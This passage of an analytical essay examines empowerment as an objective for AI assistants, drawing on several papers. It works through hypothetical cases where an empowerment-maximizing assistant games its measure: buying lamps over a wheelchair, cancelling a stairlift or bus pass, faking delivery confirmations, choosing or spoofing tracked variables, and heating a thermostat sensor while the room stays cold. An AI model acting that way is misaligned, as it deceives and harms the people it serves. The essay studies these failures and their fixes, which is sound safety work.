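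A real assistant would also add up its score over time, whereas the proposition compares scores at a single starting point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that including the scores of later states can change the comparison. In this world, it would strengthen the preference for the useless interface. A person who has entered the room they wanted can do nothing more there, so their empowerment falls to zero, while a person stuck in the hub with the board keeps high empowerment at every step.

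The robot's forced choice between offering the switches and offering the rooms matters more than any of these features. If it could leave everything working, including the switches for someone already inside a room, there would be 1,280 histories and the score would be 10.32 bits. That is more than the board alone provides, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would open the doors. The proposition therefore shows what happens when trivial control comes at the expense of useful control, not that such an assistant blocks useful control whenever it can supply trivial control.

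Even so, opening the doors adds only 1.32 bits when the board already works. Three more switches would add slightly more, because ten switches and no rooms allow 11³ = 1,331 histories. A robot with time for only one of these improvements would install the switches rather than open the doors.

### The list of goals

The board is useless only relative to the goal family, the set of candidate goals. If the family were the 64 patterns the person can make on the board in three steps, the switch interface would let them attain all 64, while the room interface would let them attain only the pattern with every switch off, which is there from the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that a different family gives different numbers but do not consider goals outside the one they use.

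In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) reached a parallel result a month earlier for agents that seek empowerment for themselves. They considered an agent that learns a set of skills before it finds out which states carry a reward. If every state is equally likely to be valuable, the expected reward from choosing the best skill is at least a fixed fraction of the information that the skills transmit to later states. Under that assumption, empowerment guarantees some usefulness, at least in worlds with a finite number of states. Myers and colleagues' guarantee for assistants depends on a similar assumption.

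The guarantee does not hold without that assumption. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that can go directly to any of K destinations. Its empowerment grows with the logarithm of K, so it has no limit. They choose rewards that vary only in ways the agent's choices cannot affect. All K destinations are therefore equally good, and the agent gains nothing from being able to choose among them, however large K is.

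They prove a similar result for continuous spaces, where the destinations can all lie within a tiny region. If the reward changes only gradually from place to place, those destinations are all worth nearly the same, however many there are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' dust particles fit this description well.

These results make it harder to dismiss the toggle board example as an artifact of one construction. Assuming that all goals are equally likely may be roughly right when the goals are places in a city, but it is hard to believe when they are settings of a switch panel.

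### Random environments

To estimate how often empowerment goes wrong in environments that weren't designed to make it fail, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the simulated person chose once among eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Any of the five outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

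The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, of which goal revelation accounted for 0.497, or 85 percent. The floor from attainment averaged 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment, which illustrates why it cannot replace the floor as the chain's lower bound.

An observer would have needed 2.32 bits to identify the goal, but most of that information stayed hidden. Nearly all the missing information, 1.687 bits, was lost because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.138 bits were lost because, in about a third of the states, the same action was the best way to pursue two goals, so the person behaved identically in both cases.

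The same state out of 50 was best for both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and for both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 percent. The paper compares this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2 percent of the time. The state with the highest goal revelation also ranked, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. In these environments, an assistant that maximized empowerment would usually have chosen a state that was also good for goal revelation.

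But the toggle board could not arise in the simulation, because every outcome was somebody's potential goal and so no channel could be trivial. With five outcomes and a single step, empowerment also could not exceed log₂ 5 bits, the same limit that applies to revelation, whereas the board's score grows with every extra step and switch. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point this out, and say that adding outcomes that matter to no goal can reduce the agreement to zero.

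Agreement between empowerment and revelation also weakened as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. On this scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

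## When cheap channels win over real help

An assistant that can make only one improvement will choose the one that adds the most bits of measured empowerment. Improvements also differ in price, so an assistant on a budget will compare them by bits per euro. We chose the prices, distances and risks in the examples below.

### Lamps or a wheelchair

Suppose the assistant has €3,000 to spend on an occupant who cannot walk and can reach only four positions in one room. An electric wheelchair costs the whole sum and lets the occupant travel anywhere within a square kilometre of the surrounding town. If the model records position to the nearest metre, the occupant can now reach about a million positions. The wheelchair therefore adds log₂ 250,000 ≈ 17.9 bits, at a cost of €167 per bit.

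Lamps with wireless switches cost €20 each, so the same money buys 150. If the occupant has time to set each one independently before the horizon ends, the lamps add 150 bits, at €20 per bit.

The wheelchair scores lower than the lamps because the scale is logarithmic, so doubling the number of places a person can reach adds only one bit, the same as one lamp. Access to every square metre of the Earth's surface, about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ in all, would add 47 bits, which the assistant could match with 47 lamps for €940.

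The result changes if the occupant can do only one thing before the horizon ends, because the lamps then add 150 outcomes instead of multiplying the total by 2¹⁵⁰. It also changes if the model records only which of 40 addresses the occupant visits.

| Assumptions | Wheelchair adds | 150 lamps add |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps combine, position to the nearest metre | 17.9 bits | 150 bits |
| One choice only, position to the nearest metre | 17.9 bits | 5.3 bits |
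| One choice only, 40 addresses | 3.5 bits | 5.3 bits |

An optimizer prefers gadgets to useful options only when the gadgets are easy to provide, the model tracks them, and the occupant has enough spare actions to operate them. The gadgets must also either combine with one another or outnumber the useful options.

### When control stays flat and when it shrinks

If the assistant buys the lamps, the score rises by 150 bits, but the occupant is as confined as before and has no more control over anything that matters. If the €3,000 could only have been spent on household gadgets, little is lost beyond the money, although anyone who reads the score as a measure of the occupant's life will be misled. If the money could have bought the wheelchair, the occupant has missed a large improvement, even though nothing got worse.

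People can lose useful control when the assistant takes away useful channels to free up money or space for trivial ones. Suppose a stairlift costs €400 a year to maintain and doubles the number of positions the occupant can reach by giving access to the upper floor. Cancelling the maintenance contract removes 1 bit of measured empowerment, but the savings buy 20 lamps that add 1 bit each, for a net gain of 19 bits. Shelves of gadgets could also make a hallway too narrow for the wheelchair.

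Attention is harder to account for, because channel capacity is calculated as if people could pick out any action without effort or error. Heitzig and Potham observe that a robot maximizing capacity would offer people as many options as possible, whereas their own measure allows for the mistakes people make with long menus. A button that calls a doctor keeps its full value in bits when the assistant surrounds it with 150 others, even if the occupant can no longer find it in an emergency.

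A fall in the empowerment score is also a poor warning that a person has lost real power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how an AI adviser can erode a person's power, rejects empowerment as a unit for measuring such losses and keeps it only as a sanity check. The measure is not connected to any reward, so a loss of empowerment does not show "what the human can still attain by their own lights."

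### Help that lowers the score

Some useful acts reduce empowerment because they use up a choice. Someone with enough money for one of eight things can buy any of them or keep the money, which gives nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits of empowerment. Buying the thing they want removes that choice and the empowerment it gave them. An assistant that scores the person's empowerment after each step therefore has a reason to delay the purchase.

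Readers of Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* raised several such cases in the comments. A tourist in a submerged submarine has few options, as does a protester who has asked to be tied to a tree. One reader pointed to a simulated lunar lander in Du and colleagues' work. The aim of the game was to land, but an assistant that gave too much weight to empowerment overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go.

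Another commenter objected that such an assistant would oppose people using their power for anything, because they might use it up. Cannell partly agreed, saying that an agent that optimized purely for someone's empowerment would always favour their long-term options over a short-term pleasure such as a $100 meal. Cannell gives this as the reason for the "(almost)" in the title.

Irreversible commands raise a related problem, because a robot that maximizes capacity has no reason to ask for confirmation. Capacity doesn't account for the person's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that must carry out one of two final actions for a person who makes mistakes. Under their goal-based measure, the robot has a reason to ask for confirmation, since the command may be an error and the person can't change it once the robot obeys. The robot also has a reason to obey eventually, so that the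 person can reach the goal. With a 10 percent error rate and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the best policy is to ask once and then obey.

### The case for looking further ahead

Cannell's answer to most of these examples is that the assistants in them are short-sighted. Over a long enough period, money, health and knowledge lead to further options, but lamps don't. A far-sighted assistant should therefore buy the wheelchair, because someone who can leave the house can earn money, see a doctor and meet people who will help them later.

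In a reply to a reader, Cannell states the claim in terms of a discount factor, the weight a planner gives each step relative to the one before. As this factor approaches 1, Cannell argues, the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of a person's measured power becomes nearly the same, for a wide class of values, as the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of what that person values. The essay makes the argument in terms of longer planning horizons and offers it as an answer to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes it. Cannell thinks that if nearly all long-term plans pass through the same stages, a measure of progress through those stages is about as safe as a proxy can be.

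On this view, the hovering lander maximizes only "myopic" empowerment. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing, landing safely would give the pilot the most options. The essay also cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked another agent from entering a tunnel where it would have had few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the agent reach the reward at the far end.

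An even simpler argument supports the reply. If the assistant gives the occupant the €3,000, the occupant can buy the 150 lamps and reach every pattern they allow, or buy the wheelchair instead. Apart from the time spent shopping, the money can therefore never score lower than the lamps. An assistant that looks far enough ahead should hand over the money.

But most of the money's score in this example comes from the lamps it could buy, since 150 lamps have 2¹⁵⁰ patterns and the town has only a million positions. Buying the wheelchair lowers the score from about 150 bits to 20, so the assistant would still have no reason to favor it. Looking ahead makes the assistant value resources, but it doesn't make the assistant place any more value on what people usually want resources for.

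### Horizons and discounting

A longer horizon also helps only if the useful option eventually provides more bits per step than the trivial one. Suppose that after 30 days of rehabilitation a person can go to any of 64 places each day, which is 6 bits a day. The alternative is a panel of 15 switches, of which the person can flip one a day or none. It provides 4 bits a day from the start. If we count whole histories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, the scores over T days are

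rehabilitation: 6 × (T − 30)
panel: 4 × T

Rehabilitation scores higher once T exceeds 90 days, as Cannell would predict. But a panel with 127 switches provides 7 bits a day and scores higher than rehabilitation at every horizon, by a margin that grows each day. The toggle board in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' proof behaves like the 127-switch panel, so a longer horizon makes that failure worse.

Counting only the final state can also undervalue real help when the horizon is long. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) mapped the score across a simulated grid for several horizons. At 32 steps the map was mostly uniform, because an agent could get from almost any cell to almost any other in that time. Someone on crutches can likewise reach nearly everything in a town within a month, so over that horizon a wheelchair adds almost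 nothing to the score, while a lamp they can switch on or off still adds a full bit.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* had already objected that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores how much an agent discounts the future. Schneider and colleagues' remedy is discounted empowerment, which adds up the capacities for all horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

E_λ = C₁ + λC₂ + λ²C₃ + …

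Here Cₖ is the capacity over k steps and λ is a discount factor of at most 1. They used the measure to train simulated agents before giving them a task. Agents trained with long horizons then learned to reach goals more quickly. The result supports Cannell's view that having options is good preparation for unknown goals. But in that grid the goals were places and the score counted places, so there were no trivial options for an agent to collect.

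Discounting favors anything that works immediately. If a lamp adds 1 bit at every horizon and rehabilitation adds b bits at every horizon beyond 30 steps, then over a long sum rehabilitation wins only if b × λ³⁰ is greater than 1. With λ at 0.95, each bit from rehabilitation counts for about a fifth as much as a bit from the lamp, so b must exceed 4.7. With λ at 0.99, b must exceed 1.35. As λ approaches 1, the lamp's advantage from working sooner disappears, but rehabilitation still gets no extra credit for being useful.

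Nobody in the debate over Cannell's essay had a firm rule for choosing the cutoff or the discount rate. A commenter argued that a short cutoff makes the assistant myopic and a long one makes it stop people from ever spending their money. Cannell suggested matching the assistant's discount rate to the human one, but warned that discounting too heavily breaks the convergence that the essay's argument relies on. Cannell preferred to let learned human values govern the short term and empowerment the long term. That design is reasonable, but it brings back the need to find out what people want.

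### The limits of a body

The action ceiling, T·log₂|A|, grows with the horizon, but it grows equally for useful and trivial control. Suppose the occupant can give one of 16 spoken commands at each of ten steps, which allows at most 40 bits. If each command sets a new bank of four lamps, 40 lamps costing €800 are enough to reach that limit, and the wheelchair then adds nothing to the score. Someone who directs a large company with the same ten commands cannot score more than 40 bits either.

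Cannell recognizes a version of this problem, noting that a command that echoes text, or a mirror, comes close to maximizing the channel capacity from a person's actions to their senses. He recommends measuring effects on the state of the world instead. This removes the advantage of devices that only feed the senses, but control over a lamp would still count, because a lamp is part of the world. A commenter proposed a more extreme case, in which the assistant puts a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions have enormous and lasting consequences, so measuring over a longer horizon doesn't expose the box as trivial, even though the person has no way to choose a good outcome.

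The essay also concedes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Capacity considers every sequence a person could type, including ones they couldn't work out, so a naive calculation treats that wealth as already theirs. It can undervalue knowledge for the same reason. A patient who doesn't know which of ten medicines works can still take any of them, so a doctor's advice doesn't change which outcomes the patient can reach and may add nothing to the score.

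Cannell proposes counting only the states a person is likely to reach, given a realistic model of what they can figure out. Advice and real money would then both add to the score. But this would not reduce the value given to lamps, since most people can use a switch.

### Where real power does win

The long-horizon reply is most convincing for a resource that every other form of control depends on, and survival is the clearest case. If the occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying before any of their actions can take effect, their score falls by 10 percent, because a dead person's actions make no difference. Treatment that removes the risk restores the score.

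How many bits the treatment adds depends on how much else the occupant controls. With only the four positions in the room, a healthy occupant scores 2 bits, so the treatment adds 0.2 bits. A €20 lamp adds 0.9 bits even if the illness goes untreated. A treatment costing €300 adds more bits per euro than a lamp only when the occupant would score over 135 bits if healthy. An assistant buying whatever adds the most bits per euro would therefore install well over 100 lamps before paying for the treatment, and the occupant could die before then.

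Limits on trivial controls can also push the assistant toward real help. If the house has only 20 sockets for lamps, a 21st lamp adds nothing, so the assistant has to raise measured empowerment another way. Better wiring, a larger home or a higher income may then be the easiest way to do that.

Resources can also give people new actions, which raises the ceiling on channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a person's power might grow in proportion to their money if they can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. Their measure counts the goals these helpers achieve as part of the person's power. Channel capacity includes the helpers' choices only if the modeller treats their actions as the person's own. Otherwise, those choices are events in the world, and unpredictable ones can lower the score. A panel of trivial extra buttons also raises the ceiling, so a growing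 set of actions favours real power only when trivial actions are hard to add.

An agent cannot reach some distant states without a particular resource. Ji and colleagues show this for agents that seek empowerment for themselves. In one of their grids, the agent picks up a key before moving to the centre of the room. In another, a narrow door connects two areas, and raising the discount factor to 0.95 makes the highest scores follow the door's position. In both grids, the agent can get more options only by gaining access to more places.

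### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

So far the assistant has had to buy its improvements. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) tested whether an agent would build improvements itself. They put agents in a simulated block world inspired by Minecraft and gave them no goal except to increase their own empowerment.

An agent had twelve actions. It could move in four directions, pick up or place a block in any of six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry only one block at a time. Before each move, it estimated the 15-step empowerment that would follow from each action and chose the action with the highest estimate. Twelve actions allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of 15 steps, far too many to check, so the agent made its estimates by trying 1,000 random sequences and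 counting the different locations where it ended up.

The first experiment compared three bodies in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. After 1,000 turns, each had left a different landscape:

| Body | What it usually did |
|---|---|
| Could climb one block | Dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels |
| Could fly | Removed and destroyed blocks, clearing the central column |
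| Could not climb | Left the ground almost untouched |

The researchers then calculated how much empowerment each landscape would give the other bodies. The climber's final world gave the climber more empowerment than it gave the flyer, and the flyer's world gave the flyer more. Salge and Polani later proposed using the measure for robots that work with people, and cited these results as a sign that it stays meaningful when an agent's body changes.

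The agent that could not climb stayed on the surface because its score there included all the places it could reach by digging down. It never used that option, like an agent that stands by a cliff and never jumps. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which an agent can return.

Two further experiments added lava, which killed any agent next to it. When a stream of lava divided the world, nearly every agent quickly built a bridge to the larger side. Picking up a block raised the agent's estimated empowerment, and placing it over the lava raised it again. When lava spread across the ground, agents built islands, dug covered caves or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials. The researchers had set no penalty for death, but dying would have cut an agent's empowerment to zero.

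These experiments show that maximizing empowerment can lead an agent to restructure its surroundings over many steps in ways that nobody specified. The results were also useful. A second agent with a similar body could have used the climber's staircase, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to build ramps.

The experiments by Salge and colleagues give little evidence about whether such an agent would avoid building trivial structures, because those structures could not raise its score. Outcomes were compared only by the agent's location, so a block mattered only if it changed where the agent could go. The first world had 72 positions, which limited the score to log₂ 72 ≈ 6.2 bits. If the agents had also tracked how the blocks were arranged, the limit would have been close to the action ceiling of 53.8 bits, and moving blocks around for no purpose would have raised the score.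 The researchers suggest that sensors for nearby blocks could give agents a reason to build "a variety of different structures".

The sampling method Salge and colleagues use also bears on the long-horizon reply. With 1,000 random action sequences, an agent can find at most 1,000 outcomes, which limits its estimate to just under 10 bits. They note that the agent may never discover distant states that only a few specific sequences reach. Qualifying for a profession is such a state, while almost any random sequence of button presses produces a new pattern of lamps. An assistant that estimated empowerment this way would tend to find the lamp patterns first, however long its horizon.

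## How the choice of tracked variables can be exploited

Lamp patterns raise an assistant's estimate of empowerment only if its model records the state of the lamps. Before computing the score, a designer must choose which features of the world to record and how finely, list the person's possible actions, set a time horizon, and decide whether the outcome is the state of the world or what the person senses. The formula for channel capacity doesn't specify any of these choices, and several of them can change the score without changing anything in the person's life.

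The designer must also decide how much knowledge to assume the occupant has. Suppose a remote control has an "on" button and an "off" button whose functions are randomly assigned each morning. An occupant who doesn't know today's arrangement can only guess. A single press has zero capacity in a model that averages over both arrangements, but 1 bit in a model that uses today's true arrangement. Salge, Glackin and Polani note that empowerment calculated with full knowledge of the situation is never lower than empowerment calculated without it. An assistant that knows the wiring of the house can therefore credit the occupant with control that only the assistant could use.

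David Abel and colleagues argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference, which includes, for example, where the observer draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings. If they are right, a designer cannot escape the problem by looking for a neutral description of the world. Some descriptions can still be better than others, since the occupant can say that a working door matters more than a tenth of a degree. Frame-dependence becomes dangerous when a designer chooses the frame carelessly, or when the system trying to raise the score can influence the choice.

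### Finer measurements and higher scores

Suppose a thermostat can be set to any temperature from 16 to 24 degrees, and the heating holds whatever temperature the occupant picks. If the model records whole degrees, there are 9 settings, and the thermostat contributes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If it records tenths of a degree, there are 81 settings and 6.34 bits. Hundredths give 801 settings and 9.65 bits. The contribution rises even though the thermostat, the heating and the occupant stay the same.

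The score has no natural stopping point as the measurements get finer. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that capacity can be infinite when actions and sensors are continuous and there is no noise, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Real systems always have some noise, but a simulation may have none, so its designer has to assume a noise level. In the approximation they describe, each independent dimension of control has a capacity of

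½ log₂(1 + P/N)

where P is the strength of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. When the signal is strong, halving the typical size of the assumed error adds about one bit per dimension. A designer who assumes sensors twice as precise therefore gives the person an extra bit for every dial in the house.

Recording some variables more finely than others can change what an assistant does. Suppose the front door and the thermostat are both broken, and the assistant has time to repair only one. A working door would let the occupant reach 40 addresses in addition to the 4 rooms of the house, which adds log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. If the model records temperature in whole degrees, repairing the door adds 0.29 bits more than repairing the thermostat. If it records tenths of a degree, repairing the thermostat adds 2.88 bits more than repairing the door.

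Rounding can even create differences in measured empowerment that don't exist in the world. In an example from Salge, Glackin and Polani, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach positions that round to 1 or to 2, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 every position it can reach rounds to 1, so it has none. A person who can shuffle only 20 centimetres would therefore score higher in an armchair on a rounding boundary, and an assistant that could move the chair would have a reason to put it there.

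The same researchers suggest steering an agent through the choice of sensors. For example, a designer who wants the agent to concentrate on changing its location can calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone. Choosing the variables is then a way of choosing a goal, although empowerment appealed to its inventors partly because nobody would have to choose one.

### What the log leaves out

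A designer will usually start with whatever the house already records, such as data from smart locks, thermostats, lamps and screens. Nothing in the house records whether a neighbour would drive the occupant to hospital, or whether the landlord would listen to a complaint.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the same difficulty for a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. The overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and limited space and attention cap the sum of their squares at 100.

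Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach their maximum of 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The measured part rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Someone who checked the site halfway through would have found both the measured and the true value improved.

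An assistant in the house can make similar trades. Suppose the occupant's bus pass costs €60 a month and the model tracks only what happens indoors. Cancelling the pass pays for three lamps, which add 3 bits to the score, and losing the pass doesn't lower it. Cancelling the stairlift contract lowered the score by one bit, which the assistant had to make up, whereas here a single lamp produces a net gain.

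The assistant can also raise the score by replacing an untracked ability with a narrower one that is tracked. For example, the occupant may have always phoned a neighbour for whatever help they needed. If the assistant replaces these calls with a touchscreen menu of eight services, it adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the score, even though the occupant can now ask for fewer things.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

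Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result about such trades. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system maximizes a proxy that increases with each of J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and eventually raises it as high as possible.

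If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a tracked attribute, which would increase the proxy. The argument holds for any method of optimization.

That outcome need not be bad, as they note, because the lowest value might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility falls below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes up, as it increases.

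For empowerment, we can treat the attributes as the bits of control a person has over different parts of life. If the tracked channels work independently, the score is the sum of their bits, so it increases with each of them, as the theorem requires. The theorem then implies that the assistant has a reason to remove all control over the omitted things. It does not guarantee unlimited harm, because control cannot fall below zero bits. The harm could range from a nuisance, if the designer left out control over the curtains, to death, if the designer left out control over food or medicine.

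The model also leaves out two facts that would protect the occupant. It assumes that every omitted attribute uses resources the assistant could put to other uses, but a friendship may use none, so the assistant would gain nothing by ending it. It also assumes that omitted attributes don't help produce the tracked ones, but in a real house, an assistant that tracks only switches still has a reason to keep the occupant well enough to press them. The theorem applies best to things that take many resources to maintain and contribute little to what the log records, such as the bus pass.

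An assistant that measures only one person's empowerment also omits other people's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an example in which a bystander's actions lead to several different futures when there is no assistant, but all lead to the same future once an assistant has learned to help someone else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of procedurally generated environments.

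### When the assistant influences what counts

In the cases so far, the designer chose the tracked variables and the assistant exploited them. An assistant that can influence the choice can raise the score much more easily. Adding a variable can never lower the score, because an extra reading cannot make a person's actions harder to tell apart. An optimizer that selects its own variables therefore has a reason to keep adding them.

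Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ran this sort of optimization by evolving an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment. The agent moved on an infinite grid around a source of a substance whose concentration fell with distance. Each candidate design placed sensors at various positions relative to the agent, and the reading showed which sensor detected the highest concentration. When the agent started some way from the source, the best designs clustered sensors roughly over the source's location. When it started further away, the best designs registered only direction, like a compass.

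These designs were sensible, and the researchers presented them as evidence that empowerment can find suitable senses for an agent without instructions. But they had to add a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate results. An assistant that chose readings to represent a person's situation would need a similar constraint, and even then it would keep the readings that best separated the person's actions, regardless of what those readings meant to the person.

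Many assistants learn their description of the world from data, so they can also affect it less directly. A learned description can leave out static, as in Bastankhah and colleagues' theorem, but it can also leave out things people use. Suppose the front door jams, and the assistant retrains its model on data from the following months. The door never moves in these data, so the new description may omit it. If it does, empowerment scores calculated with that description will not show the loss of the door, and repairing it might not change the scores until the assistant has learned about doors again.

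Errors in the world model can have the same effect as extra sensors. Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the value it calculates with its own model, and the model's quality can skew that value. If an assistant's model wrongly predicts that the occupant can climb the stairs, the upper floor counts towards the score with or without a stairlift.

Heitzig and Potham warn that this could happen to their own goal-based measure. They say that faults in how developers train the world model, how finely it divides the world and which goals it includes could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. They do not demonstrate that a trained system would develop such a model, but there is a clear incentive wherever the same process both shapes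 the model and is rewarded for a high score.

Heitzig and Potham also mention predictions that alter what they predict. An assistant that forecasts that the occupant will never use the back door might stop maintaining it, which would make the forecast come true. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers might deal with this by asking the model counterfactual questions.

### Gaming the list of goals

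A measure based on attainable goals still depends on a choice of variables, because someone has to decide which goals to include. Heitzig and Potham observe that a set of goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. If a person can attain k goals with certainty, their individual power is log₂ k. Suppose the list contains 500 breakfast cereals and one entry for medical treatment. Losing access to treatment then lowers the person's power from log₂ 501 to log₂ 500, or by about 0.003 bits.

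Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot maximizing a measure of this kind can exploit the choice of the measure's goal family. They have announced a companion manuscript about this failure and an architectural fix for it.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose their own fix, which is to derive the list of goals from the model's states instead of letting the designer choose it. Each possible state would be a goal or, where different paths can lead to the same state, each possible continuation of the history would be. Nobody could then pad the list with cereals directly. But the number of goals would depend on the resolution of the states, so a thermostat recorded in tenths of a degree would again count for twice as many bits as one recorded in whole degrees.

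This repair also brings back the preference for the toggle board. In the example with seven switches, four rooms and three steps, every pattern of flips and waits would become a goal. If we ignore discounting, the toggle board offers 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 continuations of up to three steps, or 9.19 bits, while the room interface offers 16, or 4 bits. The original measure avoided this only because its goal family left out patterns of switches.

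Another safeguard is to limit how hard the assistant optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss this approach. Heitzig and Potham use a version in which the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power expected from the action, in bits, and β sets how strongly the robot maximizes. One reason they give is that their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and full maximization could drive those aspects to undesirable values.

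With β = 1, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely to be chosen. If the same rule were applied to channel capacity, cancelling the stairlift contract, which gains a net 19 bits, would be about 500,000 times as likely as keeping it. Soft maximization handles small errors in the score well, but errors from trivial channels can be as large as the action ceiling allows.

### False displays and hidden details

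If the outcome is defined as what the person senses, the assistant can raise the score by changing what reaches the person's senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that rewrites an agent's observations. They argued that an agent whose reward is part of its observations would use the box instead of improving the world. An assistant that maximizes a person's sensor-based empowerment could apply such a box to that person's observations.

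The false display would have to be interactive to raise the score, since a film or static adds nothing. If each of a panel's 64 buttons brings up a different message confirming that a doctor, a taxi or a meal is on its way, the panel adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits, whether or not anyone has received the order.

A faked delivery may score higher than a real one. If 11 in 100 real deliveries bring the opposite of what the occupant ordered, a choice between two meals has only half a bit of influence on what the occupant senses. If the assistant fakes a delivery scene that always matches the order, the choice has a full bit of influence, and the assistant needs no food.

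People may not notice the difference between trivial and real control. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes how repeated interactions with a highly capable AI could reduce a person's real ability to affect the world while leaving their experience of agency intact. This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental finding. A sensor-based score cannot detect such a gap between real and experienced agency.

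A world-state measure excludes the empty confirmations but includes differences that people cannot perceive. If the occupant cannot feel temperature differences smaller than half a degree, they can tell apart at most 17 thermostat settings, or 4.09 bits. A world-state model that records hundredths of a degree still gives 9.65 bits.

A designer could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in the world and the person can perceive the difference. The table compares four panels with 64 buttons each, for a person who presses one button. The world-state model here tracks the services, the lamps and the memory chip, but not the messages on the screen.

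| What the buttons do | Senses | World state | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver 64 real services | 6 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Set 64 lamp patterns | 6 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Show 64 false confirmations | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Set a hidden memory chip to 64 values | 0 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |

Requiring an effect to be both real and visible excludes the false messages and the hidden chip, but it also excludes any vote or donation whose effect the person never sees. The lamps still score the same as the services, because a lamp pattern meets both requirements.

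### Fixing the variables in advance

A designer can block the easiest ways of inflating the score by writing down the variables, their resolution and any list of goals before the assistant starts work, and keeping them where the assistant cannot change them. The thermostat then stays at whole degrees, and the assistant can neither subdivide the cereals nor choose its own sensors. If the variables were fixed before anyone thought of installing lamps, 150 new lamps add nothing to the score.

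The assistant could still use trivial channels that are already on the list, or put the armchair on a rounding boundary. A fixed definition also doesn't protect the instruments. If the heating fails, the assistant could place a small heater next to the temperature sensor and wire it to the occupant's dial. The sensor would again register all nine settings, and the score would return to 3.17 bits while the room stayed cold.

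A fixed list also omits useful things that its designer did not foresee. If a clinic starts offering video appointments, access to them adds no more to the score than the 150 lamps do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this situation in their theorem about a proxy that is both incomplete and unchanging.

They examine two remedies. One is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, which would protect the bus pass. If the proxy values the tracked attributes correctly under that condition, any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the person. But they acknowledge that it is hard to require a robot not to affect a large and unknown set of things.

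The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This guarantees very little by itself. In the worst case, the system destroys a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it tracks, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system gives up omitted attributes only to increase tracked ones, and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. If the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most to the person per unit of resources, each round leaves the person better off, until other attributes matter equally. Regular revision combined with a ban on affecting omitted attributes can lead to the best achievable state.

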